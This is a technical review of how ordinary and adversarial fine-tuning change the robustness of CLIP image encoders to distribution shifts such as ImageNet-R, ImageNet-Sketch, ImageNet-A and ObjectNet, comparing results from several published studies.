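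The choice of reference also affects comparisons of CLIP before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ImageNet tends to raise CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, because the model has now trained on that dataset, and this raises the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. Effective robustness would then fall even if the model classified every sketch and painting exactly as before. Shifted accuracy does not depend on the reference, so a drop in it is more direct evidence that the encoder has lost some capability.

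## What does ordinary fine-tuning do to CLIP's effective robustness?

Zero-shot CLIP is less accurate on ImageNet than the best classifiers trained on ImageNet, so a natural next step is to train CLIP on the dataset's labelled photographs. The two common methods both use a head, a final layer that turns an image's embedding into one score per class. Training only the head, with the image encoder frozen, produces a linear classifier (or linear probe), while end-to-end fine-tuning trains both the head and the encoder. Either method raises ImageNet accuracy by roughly 9 to 13 percentage points, but average accuracy under distribution shift usually falls.

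### Gains on ImageNet, losses on most shifts

Radford and colleagues reported the first measurements in the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of their best model, a ViT-L/14 that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equate with about three years of progress on the benchmark. Accuracy also rose on ImageNet-V2 but fell on the other four image sets, by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The encoder was unchanged, so these losses came entirely from replacing the text embeddings with a classifier fitted to photographs.

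Radford and colleagues did not know whether end-to-end fine-tuning would have the same effect. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues tested both methods on the same model in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). Their end-to-end run started from a head built from CLIP's text embeddings, so the model began training with its zero-shot accuracy.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear classifier | End-to-end | Change, zero-shot to end-to-end |
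|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | +9.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | −9.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | −12.3 |
| Average of the five shifts | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | −4.8 |

Training the encoder as well as the head added one point on ImageNet and cost a further 10.7 points on ImageNet-A.

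Measured against the line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ordinary classifiers, these three models have effective robustness of about 38, 27 and 21 points. End-to-end fine-tuning therefore removed about 17 points. Only 5 of those come from a drop in accuracy under distribution shift. The other 12 come from the rise in ImageNet accuracy from 77% to 86%, because the line predicts higher accuracy under shift for a model with higher ImageNet accuracy.

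The size of the loss depends on training settings that barely change ImageNet accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller ViT-B/16 for ten epochs at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Someone who picks the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy alone could easily choose the less robust model. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones largely removed this sensitivity.

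### When the robustness disappears

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured effective robustness after every epoch instead of only at the end. It mainly studied BiT models, which are large image classifiers. Those fine-tuned on ImageNet had been pre-trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images. Their effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Models trained from scratch never had significant effective robustness.

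Effective robustness declined even though accuracy rose on both ImageNet and the shifted images, because accuracy on the shifted images rose too slowly to stay as far above the line. The pattern persisted when Andreassen and colleagues changed the learning rate, the loss, or whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network.

At their peak, the pre-trained models also made different mistakes from ordinary classifiers. Every ordinary classifier in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test images. The best BiT model got 10% of these images right, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8% right.

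Fine-tuning may reduce effective robustness because the model forgets its pre-training data. To test this, researchers mixed ImageNet images into the training data while fine-tuning an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The model's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing, but this was not enough to raise its effective robustness, at least in this small model. Training on easier or harder examples at different stages didn't solve the problem either.

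This study includes CLIP only as two finished models, zero-shot and with a linear classifier, so the curve for BiT may not apply to it exactly. BiT starts fine-tuning with an untrained head for the new classes, while CLIP with a text-based head starts with high effective robustness, which leaves little room for an early rise. On ImageNet-V2, the two still seem to end at the same point. By the line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for that test set, Wortsman and colleagues' zero-shot model has about 6 points of effective robustness and their end-to-end fine-tuned model has none. The 6.3-point gain on ImageNet-V2 is thus about half of what would be expected from an ordinary classifier with the same rise on ImageNet.

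Radford and colleagues saw a similar decline as they gave the linear classifier more labelled data. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less robust, and its robustness advantage shrank further with more images.

### The feature-distortion argument

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer an explanation for why training the encoder does more damage than training the head. They analyse a simplified model in which the encoder is a matrix $B$, the head is a vector $v$, and the output for input $x$ is $v^\top B x$. With the training inputs as the rows of $X$ and the correct outputs in $Y$, the loss is the squared error

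$$L(v,B) = \|XB^\top v - Y\|_2^2$$

and its gradient with respect to the encoder is

$$\nabla_B L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

Because the final factor is $X$, each row of the gradient is a combination of training inputs. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $\nabla_B L\,u = 0$, and the features $Bu$ never change. Fine-tuning therefore changes features only along the directions found in the training data.

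This becomes a problem when the head starts random. The initial predictions are wrong, so the error in the brackets is large and the head must change a lot. The encoder changes too, because training in very small steps keeps $vv^\top - BB^\top$ constant. The head ends up fitted to the altered features and makes wrong predictions from the unaltered ones.

An example with two inputs and one feature shows this effect. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$, pre-training has already found the right feature, $B = (1, 1)$, and every training input has $x_2 = 0$. A linear probe trains only the output weight $v$ and learns $v = 1$, which is correct for all inputs. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes $v$ to about 0.79 and the first entry of $B$ to about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the second entry of $B$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is always 0 in training,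 so the model now computes $x_1 + 0.79x_2$.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the error outside the training directions has a lower bound, which grows with the head's initial misalignment. The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not avoid it. They propose LP-FT, which trains the head alone first (linear probing) and then fine-tunes the whole model. A well-fitted head leaves little error to correct, so fine-tuning barely changes the encoder. In the example above, the gradient is zero once $v = 1$, so fine-tuning changes nothing. The proof that LP-FT works covers only the ideal case where the pre-trained features are already perfect.

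Across ten distribution shifts, average accuracy on the shifted data was 59.3% for end-to-end fine-tuning, 66.2% for linear probing and 68.9% for LP-FT (linear probing followed by full fine-tuning). LP-FT also had the highest average accuracy on the original test sets.

Direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On Living-17, an animal classification task, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 moved the embeddings of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The shifted images moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far as the familiar ones. In the linear theory, features outside the training directions do not move at all. LP-FT reduced both movements by a factor of about 20. This is better evidence that a poor initial head causes large changes to the encoder than that the changes are confined to certain directions.

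The ranking of the methods also depends on the setting. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains and found the reverse order, with linear probing the least robust to distribution shift, at 61%, and full fine-tuning the most robust, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues had limited their claim to good pre-trained features and large shifts. When they used a weaker pre-trained model on Living-17, fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift by 71% to 66%. The 2025 study also found that models fine-tuned on realistic images, the domain closest to the pre-training data, were less robust than models fine-tuned on infographics or quick drawings. ImageNet consists of photographs, so fine-tuning on it may be comparatively harmful to robustness.

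### What changes when the head comes from text

CLIP doesn't need a randomly initialized head, because its text embeddings already form a classification head. Kumar and colleagues suggested starting from these embeddings, and *Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) did so in its end-to-end baseline. (The 2026 paper by Xing and colleagues has a similar title but is about attacks.) The table gives the 2022 paper's results for ViT-B/16, including those for FLYP, the method it proposed. The last column uses the line from Crabbé and colleagues.

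| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet | Average shifted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 48.3% | 50.0% | 55.4% | 58.7% | 30 |
| Linear probe | 79.9% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 52.1% | 57.2% | 18 |
| End-to-end, text-based head | 81.3% | 71.2% | 66.1% | 46.1% | 37.8% | 53.3% | 54.9% | 14 |
| LP-FT | 81.7% | 72.1% | 73.5% | 50.3% | 47.6% | 58.2% | 60.3% | 19 |
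| FLYP | 82.6% | 73.0% | 71.4% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 58.7% | 60.2% | 18 |

Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned the same CLIP model in the standard way, with a randomly initialized head, and reached similar ImageNet accuracy (81.7%). Their model scored only 52.4% on ImageNet-R, 40.5% on ImageNet-Sketch and 27.8% on ImageNet-A. Initializing the head from text embeddings may therefore prevent about half of the damage on ImageNet-R. But the two groups also used different learning rates and batch sizes, and Wortsman and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can make a large difference.

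Fine-tuning from the text-based head still causes substantial losses, so a random start cannot be the only cause. A weaker version of the argument still applies, because the text-based head initially gets nearly a third of ImageNet wrong and the encoder changes as fine-tuning corrects these errors. LP-FT starts from a better-fitted head and keeps 7.4 points more on ImageNet-R.

TeCoA and PMG-AFT freeze the head, so the mismatch between a new head and old features cannot arise. In the linear model, the output for a direction $u$ outside the training data is $v^\top Bu$, which stays the same because fine-tuning changes neither $v$ nor $Bu$. The theory therefore gives no reason for accuracy to fall in those directions. If an encoder trained under a frozen text-based head does lose accuracy on sketches, the cause must be something the linear model leaves out, or lie in directions that sketches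 share with photographs.

### Fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss

The baselines above use cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. FLYP (Finetune Like You Pretrain) instead uses the contrastive loss from CLIP's pre-training. It pairs each labelled image with a caption, made by inserting the class name into a randomly chosen template. Training updates both the image and text encoders, and the resulting model classifies images the same way zero-shot CLIP does.

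FLYP beat end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet and on all five distribution shifts. Compared with LP-FT, it scored about a point higher on ImageNet and matched its average accuracy across the shifts. FLYP's average was also slightly above zero-shot CLIP's, mostly because it was 11 points ahead on ImageNet-V2. It was 6 points behind zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R.

Goyal and colleagues found no single part of the method that explained its benefit. Switching to cross-entropy while still training both encoders made the results worse, as did keeping the contrastive loss but freezing the text encoder. Using one template instead of 80 made no difference. They also tried removing the loss terms that, when a batch contains two images of the same class, push each image away from the other's correct caption. This apparent fix lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a medical dataset with two classes. They concluded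 that matching the pre-training procedure exactly helps, but they could not explain why.

Later work has also found ways to raise ImageNet accuracy while losing less robustness to distribution shift than in the original experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) limits how far fine-tuning can change the embeddings, using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an embedding down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The resulting ViT-B/16 reached 82.9% on ImageNet and had the highest average shifted accuracy of the methods compared. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions, and reports gains over standard fine-tuning on ImageNet and all five shifts. Ordinary fine-tuning still doesn't protect against adversarial attacks. In *The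 Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which tests both ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning, the end-to-end and FLYP models have almost no robust accuracy.

### How much robustness remains

Radford and colleagues wrote that CLIP lost most, but not all, of its effective robustness after they trained a linear classifier on all of ImageNet. Crabbé and colleagues, however, fine-tuned many CLIP models on ImageNet and found that these typically kept about half of their effective robustness. The last column of the table again applies their line to rounded accuracies.

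| Model and pre-training data | ImageNet, before → after | Average shifted, before → after | Effective robustness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, OpenAI | 60% → 76% | 44% → 43% | 21 → 8 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 63% → 78% | 50% → 45% | 25 → 8 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68% → 81% | 60% → 55% | 31 → 15 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 75% → 85% | 72% → 67% | 38 → 21 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 73% → 84% | 64% → 64% | 32 → 20 |
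| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 32% → 69% | 18% → 30% | 7 → 1 |

OpenAI's models keep between about a third (ViT-B/32) and over half (ViT-L/14) of their effective robustness after fine-tuning. The last two rows show that a fall in effective robustness may be a poor measure of lost abilities. The LAION model lost 12 points of effective robustness with no change in average shifted accuracy, and the YFCC model lost nearly all of its effective robustness while becoming much more accurate on shifted images.

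The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement with Radford and colleagues. Their average also included video frames, and they measured ImageNet accuracy on matching classes. The effective robustness that remains after fine-tuning also varies across shifts. Andreassen and colleagues found that it vanished on ImageNet-V2 but not on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

Crabbé and colleagues also compared each layer of the networks before and after fine-tuning, and often found the largest change in the encoder's last layer. In many zero-shot models, a few components of that layer's output are far larger than the rest, and these outliers disappeared after fine-tuning. When the researchers moved gradually from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, the outliers and effective robustness decreased together. The outliers are therefore a useful sign of robustness, but this doesn't show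 that they cause it.

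## Do adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders keep their effective robustness?

Adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders keep part of their effective robustness, from nearly all of it on sketches to less than half on ImageNet-A, depending on the training loss and the kind of shift. Most of the evidence comes from two papers about adversarial attacks, one by Schlarmann et al. and one by Xing et al. Both report clean accuracy on natural-shift test sets, but neither compares it with the trend among ordinary classifiers. The estimates below therefore combine their accuracies with that trend.

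### Models with equal ImageNet accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet four times, using TeCoA and FARE, each at perturbation sizes of 2/255 and 4/255. All four runs used the same images, optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs, so the models differ only in the loss and the perturbation size. The table gives clean accuracy on every image in each test set.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
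|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.9% | 87.9% | 59.6% |
| TeCoA² | 80.2% | 80.1% | 58.4% |
| FARE² | 74.2% | 85.5% | 59.7% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 75.2% | 74.3% | 54.2% |
| FARE⁴ | 70.4% | 80.2% | 56.7% |

Zero-shot CLIP, FARE² and TeCoA⁴ are within a point of each other on ImageNet, but their scores on ImageNet-R range from 74.3% to 87.9%. To turn such gaps into effective robustness, let $a$ be the ImageNet accuracy of the original model $f$ and $a'$ that of the fine-tuned model $f'$. The change in effective robustness is

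$$\rho(f') - \rho(f) = \tau(f') - \big[\beta(a') - \beta(a)\big]$$

Here $\tau(f')$ is the change in shifted accuracy, and the bracket is the change that the trend among ordinary classifiers would predict.

TeCoA⁴'s ImageNet accuracy is only 0.3 points above CLIP's, so any plausible trend line predicts nearly the same shifted accuracy for both models. TeCoA⁴'s drops of 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and 5.4 on ImageNet-Sketch are therefore losses of effective robustness. They are also far too large to be sampling error, because with 30,000 and 50,000 test images respectively, each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about half a point or less.

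FARE² lost much less. It scores 2.4 points below CLIP on ImageNet-R and matches it on ImageNet-Sketch. Its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the trend accounts for a little of the ImageNet-R drop, and the loss of effective robustness there is at most 2.4 points.

The same reasoning shows that FARE preserves more effective robustness than TeCoA at equal perturbation size. FARE⁴ beats TeCoA⁴ by 5.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.5 on ImageNet-Sketch, even though it is 4.8 points less accurate on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier with lower ImageNet accuracy would also do worse on shifted images, so FARE⁴'s advantage in effective robustness must be larger than these gaps. At 2/255, FARE leads by 5.4 and 1.3 points on the same datasets, despite being 6 points behind on ImageNet.

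TeCoA⁴ was fine-tuned with labels, which complicates its comparison with CLIP. FARE⁴, which was fine-tuned without them, lost 4.5 points on ImageNet. Adversarial training may have made TeCoA⁴ less accurate in general too, with the labels offsetting the loss only on ImageNet. Part of its lost effective robustness would then reflect a closer fit to ImageNet, the reference set, which is the problem Shi and colleagues raised. But its 13.6-point drop on renditions does not depend on the reference set.

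These losses are still small compared with those on datasets whose classes are not in ImageNet. TeCoA⁴ fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models and from 79.2% to 38.4% on flowers. Across Schlarmann and colleagues' 13 datasets, which include these two, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, TeCoA⁴ averages 18.9 points below CLIP. That average drop greatly overstates the loss on ImageNet classes in an unfamiliar style.

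### When ImageNet accuracy changes

The ImageNet accuracies of TeCoA² and FARE⁴ are not close to CLIP's, so the bracketed term in the formula cannot be ignored. Its sign is known even without a fitted line, because the trend slopes upwards. If fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy, the trend predicts higher shifted accuracy, so any drop in shifted accuracy is a lower bound on the loss of effective robustness. TeCoA² gained 5.3 points on ImageNet, so it lost at least 7.8 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. If fine-tuning lowers ImageNet accuracy, the drop is an upper bound instead. FARE⁴'s ImageNet accuracy fell, so it lost at most 7.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 2.9 on ImageNet-Sketch.

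Narrowing these ranges requires a line for each test set. The line from Crabbé and colleagues describes an average over five shifts, but it also suits ImageNet-R. For a ResNet-50 with 76.1% accuracy on ImageNet, it predicts 35.2%, close to the 35.1% that Wang, Jia and colleagues measured on ImageNet-R. The same network scored only 22.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Lowering the line to pass through that point, while keeping its slope, gives a rough trend for sketches. The table shows the resulting estimates, in percentage points relative to zero-shot CLIP.

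| Model | Change on ImageNet | Change on ImageNet-R | Effective robustness, ImageNet-R | Change on ImageNet-Sketch | Effective robustness, ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA² | +5.3 | −7.8 | −13 | −1.2 | −5 |
| FARE² | −0.7 | −2.4 | −2 | +0.1 | +1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | +0.3 | −13.6 | −14 | −5.4 | −6 |
| FARE⁴ | −4.5 | −7.7 | −4 | −2.9 | 0 |

By this estimate, the two TeCoA models lost almost the same amount of effective robustness. TeCoA² is 4 to 6 points more accurate than TeCoA⁴ on all three test sets, which is about the gap expected between two ordinary classifiers at those levels of accuracy. Doubling the perturbation size made TeCoA less accurate overall but hardly moved it closer to the trend. TeCoA² would still be the better choice for classifying paintings, since it is 5.8 points more accurate on ImageNet-R.

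FARE⁴'s drop on sketches is about what the trend predicts from its lower ImageNet accuracy, but the trend explains only about half of its drop on renditions (ImageNet-R). The trend's slope would have to be about 1.6 instead of 0.76 to explain the whole ImageNet-R drop. An intermediate slope would leave 1 to 3 points unexplained.

All four encoders are still far above the trend for ordinary classifiers. An ordinary classifier with TeCoA⁴'s ImageNet accuracy would score about 34% on ImageNet-R and 22% on ImageNet-Sketch, while TeCoA⁴ scores 74.3% and 54.2%. TeCoA⁴ had the largest losses of the four, yet it kept about three quarters of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNet-R and 85% on ImageNet-Sketch.

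### Larger losses on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

CLIP's advantage extends beyond renditions and sketches. Xing and colleagues also tested unusual photographs, using the smaller ViT-B/32 model and an attack limit of 1/255. They used PMG-AFT as a baseline for their own method and fine-tuned on ImageNet, whereas Wang and colleagues had used TinyImageNet. They generated the attacked images for each batch with two steps of PGD, and stopped training once robust accuracy on TinyImageNet had not improved for ten epochs.

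| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP | PMG-AFT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 61.7% | +2.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 65.1% | 59.9% | −5.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 39.5% | 36.9% | −2.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 29.7% | 12.3% | −17.4 |
| ObjectNet | 33.3% | 21.5% | −11.8 |

PMG-AFT became more accurate on ImageNet and less accurate on all four shifts. Xing and colleagues take the ImageNet gain as a sign that the model had in some way memorised ImageNet's data distribution, even though it trained on attacked images. Because ImageNet accuracy rose, each drop in shifted accuracy is again a lower bound on the lost effective robustness. The bounds are fairly tight because, with the lines used above, a 2-point gain on ImageNet raises the expected shifted accuracy by only about a point. The estimated losses are around 6 points on ImageNet-R and 3 on ImageNet-Sketch, so PMG-AFT kept roughly 85% of CLIP's effective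 robustness on both.

On ImageNet-A, PMG-AFT kept only about 40% of CLIP's effective robustness. Ordinary classifiers with around 60% accuracy on ImageNet score close to chance on this set, so nearly all of CLIP's 29.7% accuracy and PMG-AFT's 12.3% counts as effective robustness. The ImageNet-A trend bends near 76% ImageNet accuracy, which is too high to affect this comparison.

On ObjectNet, PMG-AFT lost over a third of the images that CLIP had classified correctly. It is hard to say how much effective robustness this represents, because the scores seem to cover all 313 of ObjectNet's classes. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers can't be scored on all 313, so there is no trend line for comparison. Wang, Jia and colleagues measured 43.6% for the same CLIP model on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, while Xing and colleagues measured 33.3%. The harder choice among 313 classes would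 explain the gap. The drop under PMG-AFT may also be partly due to the 200 classes that the fine-tuning data did not cover.

The largest losses were thus on photographs, even though ImageNet consists of photographs. One possible reason is that ImageNet-A contains only images that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified, so an encoder that becomes more like an ImageNet classifier should do worse on it. This would not explain the loss on ObjectNet, whose photographs were not selected for being hard to classify.

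Schlarmann and colleagues did not test FARE on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet, so it is unknown whether FARE protects CLIP's accuracy on unusual photographs. FARE² looks almost undamaged on renditions and sketches, but PMG-AFT would also look only mildly damaged if judged on those two sets alone. Neither paper reports results on ImageNet-V2, where CLIP's effective robustness was smallest to begin with.

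### What the encoders gained under attack

Adversarial fine-tuning caused these losses, but it also made the encoders much harder to attack, on shifted images as well as on ImageNet. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from each test set with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. Each cell below gives robust accuracy at 2/255, then at 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
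|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| TeCoA² | 62.3% / 37.3% | 58.8% / 36.7% | 45.2% / 32.8% |
| FARE² | 46.1% / 16.6% | 56.5% / 25.6% | 38.3% / 22.5% |
| TeCoA⁴ | 60.6% / 44.3% | 59.2% / 41.9% | 43.0% / 34.2% |
| FARE⁴ | 52.4% / 33.3% | 61.6% / 40.6% | 41.6% / 30.9% |

Resistance to attacks carried over well to new styles. TeCoA⁴'s robust accuracy at 2/255 is about 80% of its clean accuracy on all three sets, and FARE⁴'s is 73% to 77%. Among images that the models recognise, attacks are therefore about as likely to succeed on paintings as on photographs.

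TeCoA⁴ lost more clean accuracy than FARE⁴ on ImageNet-R, but was not clearly more accurate there under attack. Each robust accuracy was measured on 1,000 images, so its 95% margin of error is about 3 points. On ImageNet-R, the two models are within 2.4 points of each other at both attack sizes. On ImageNet-Sketch, TeCoA⁴ leads by 1.4 points at 2/255 and 3.3 points at 4/255, too little to be conclusive. Its lead under attack is clear only on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on.

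FARE² preserved CLIP's clean accuracy best but is the weakest against larger attacks. At 4/255, its robust accuracy on ImageNet-R was 25.6%, compared with 40.6% for FARE⁴. FARE⁴'s clean accuracy was 5.3 points lower than FARE²'s.

Xing and colleagues used PGD-10 at 1/255. The last column shows PMG-AFT's robust accuracy as a share of its clean accuracy.

| Test set | Zero-shot CLIP, robust | PMG-AFT, robust | PMG-AFT, robust as share of clean |
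|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.1% | 39.4% | 64% |
| ImageNet-R | 6.3% | 41.0% | 68% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.1% | 25.1% | 68% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.1% | 3.0% | 24% |
| ObjectNet | 0.1% | 9.6% | 45% |

They conclude that the gains on ImageNet carry over only partly to other kinds of image, since robust accuracy rose by 38 points on ImageNet but by less on every shift. On renditions and sketches, however, the gains are smaller because PMG-AFT recognises fewer of the images to begin with, or because CLIP started slightly higher. Among the images it does recognise, it resists attacks as well as it does on ImageNet. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, even the images it classifies correctly are easy to attack, probably because it classifies many of them correctly by only a small margin, so a small change is enough to alter the prediction.

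ImageNet-A is the worst case for both clean and robust accuracy. PMG-AFT lost 17.4 points of clean accuracy there and gained less than 3 points of robust accuracy. These robust accuracies are slightly too high because they were measured with PGD-10, a weak attack. PMG-AFT's robust accuracy on ImageNet was 37.2% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation size.

### Sources of error

The comparisons above use accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200. TeCoA⁴ could match CLIP overall and still be worse on photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, so some of its 13.6-point drop might not be due to style. TeCoA⁴ would have to be roughly 9 points worse on those photographs to explain the entire drop, assuming the same slope as before. That is unlikely for two models with equal overall accuracy, but only a test on those 200 classes could rule out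 a smaller effect. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so this problem doesn't affect the 5.4-point loss there.

Schlarmann and colleagues averaged the text embeddings from a set of prompt templates for each class, while Xing and colleagues used one sentence per class, such as "This is an artistic rendering of" followed by the class name for ImageNet-R. Zero-shot ViT-B/32 scores 62.2% on ImageNet with the averaged templates and 59.8% with the single sentence. PMG-AFT scores 61.7%, between the two, so its gain over CLIP may partly come from adapting to one particular wording. With better prompts for both models, the gain on ImageNet might disappear. The drops in shifted accuracy would then be direct estimates of the lost effective robustness, as they are for TeCoA⁴, rather than lower bounds.

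Both papers give a single figure for each model and test set, without error bars. Sampling error in clean accuracy is small, at most about a point even on the 7,500 images of ImageNet-A, but retraining the same model might give a different result. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained their method three times and found a standard deviation of 0.7 points in clean ImageNet accuracy. Variation of that size could account for FARE²'s small differences from CLIP on sketches, but not for the drops of 5 to 17 points. But the standard deviation can be larger on other kinds of image, and it reached 5.7 points on a set of satellite photographs.

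Differences between implementations are a bigger concern. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ViT-B/32 encoders trained with TeCoA on ImageNet at 1/255. The encoder released by Mao and colleagues scored 54.6% on ImageNet, while the one Schlarmann and colleagues trained scored 70.3%. Zero-shot CLIP scores 62.2%, so whether fine-tuning raises or lowers ImageNet accuracy depends on the training settings. An ImageNet-R result reported for "TeCoA" or "PMG-AFT" therefore describes one particular training run.

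### Encoders that still need testing

Five fine-tuned encoders are a small sample from which to generalize, and many newer methods have not been tested on these shifts in the papers that introduced them. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their method on 16 datasets, as did Yu, Zhang and Xu (2026) in *Complementary Text-Guided Attention for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, but neither set includes ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet.

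Both papers mainly use TinyImageNet for fine-tuning, which makes their encoders quite different from the five above. Yu and colleagues report that PMG-AFT trained this way scores 35.9% on ImageNet, down from 59.2% for zero-shot CLIP. Zhang and colleagues report 23.7% for the same method, dataset, architecture and perturbation size, which again suggests that implementations differ a lot. Because ImageNet accuracy falls so much, the drop in shifted accuracy would give only an upper bound on the loss of effective robustness. The trend line is also unreliable at such low accuracy, so shifted accuracy would be more informative than effective robustness for these encoders.

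More encoders suitable for such tests already exist. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) applied TeCoA and FARE at 4/255 to three further CLIP models, all pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs from LAION. One of them, ConvNeXt-B, is convolutional, so testing it would show whether the robustness losses are specific to vision transformers.

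Croce and colleagues also found a task on which adversarial fine-tuning makes CLIP better on unattacked images. In the NIGHTS dataset, people saw a reference image and chose which of two other images was more similar to it. Zero-shot ViT-L/14 embeddings matched the human choice in 81.7% of cases, compared with 87.2% for FARE⁴ and 89.1% for TeCoA⁴. The same two fine-tuned encoders lost 7.7 and 13.6 points on the renditions in ImageNet-R, so fine-tuning did not degrade their embeddings uniformly.

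## Does adversarial fine-tuning cost more than ordinary fine-tuning?

Adversarial fine-tuning with attacks as large as 4/255 lowers the accuracy of CLIP's smaller models under distribution shift much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. With smaller attacks or a larger model, it can lower accuracy on renditions and sketches less than ordinary fine-tuning does. The most direct comparison of the two is in *The Geometry of Robustness*, by Chopra, Halbe and colleagues.

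### Both kinds of fine-tuning in one study

Chopra and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. For the adversarial methods, they attacked the training images with 10-step PGD at 4/255. They tested TeCoA, FARE, PMG-AFT and LAAT, which pulls attacked images towards fixed text embeddings ("anchors") of their classes. They write that all methods shared the same prompts, preprocessing and optimisation schedule. The table gives clean accuracy.

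| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.35% | 56.48% | 41.44% | 68.83% | 32.69% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 63.75% | 43.34% | 60.85% | 22.47% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 41.10% | 25.89% | 44.54% | 5.11% |
| FARE | 47.38% | 39.00% | 28.63% | 47.79% | 5.97% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 43.50% | 31.10% | 50.30% | 8.22% |
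| LAAT | 55.46% | 42.30% | 30.15% | 48.90% | 12.23% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 8.0 points on ImageNet-R and 10.2 on ImageNet-A, but raised it on the other three sets. The adversarial methods lowered accuracy on all five, with the largest drops also on ImageNet-R (19 to 24 points) and ImageNet-A (20 to 28 points).

Ordinary fine-tuning raises CLIP's accuracy on new photographs but lowers it on renditions, so the average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R barely changes, from 55.6% for zero-shot CLIP to 56.0% after fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned with the adversarial methods average between 37.2% and 41.6%.

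The adversarial methods did gain some resistance to attacks. Under one of AutoAttack's attacks at 4/255, the ordinarily fine-tuned model had no robust accuracy on any of the five sets, while the adversarial methods kept 14% to 27% on ImageNet and 17% to 22% on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-A, they all stayed below 2%, despite losing at least 20 points of clean accuracy there.

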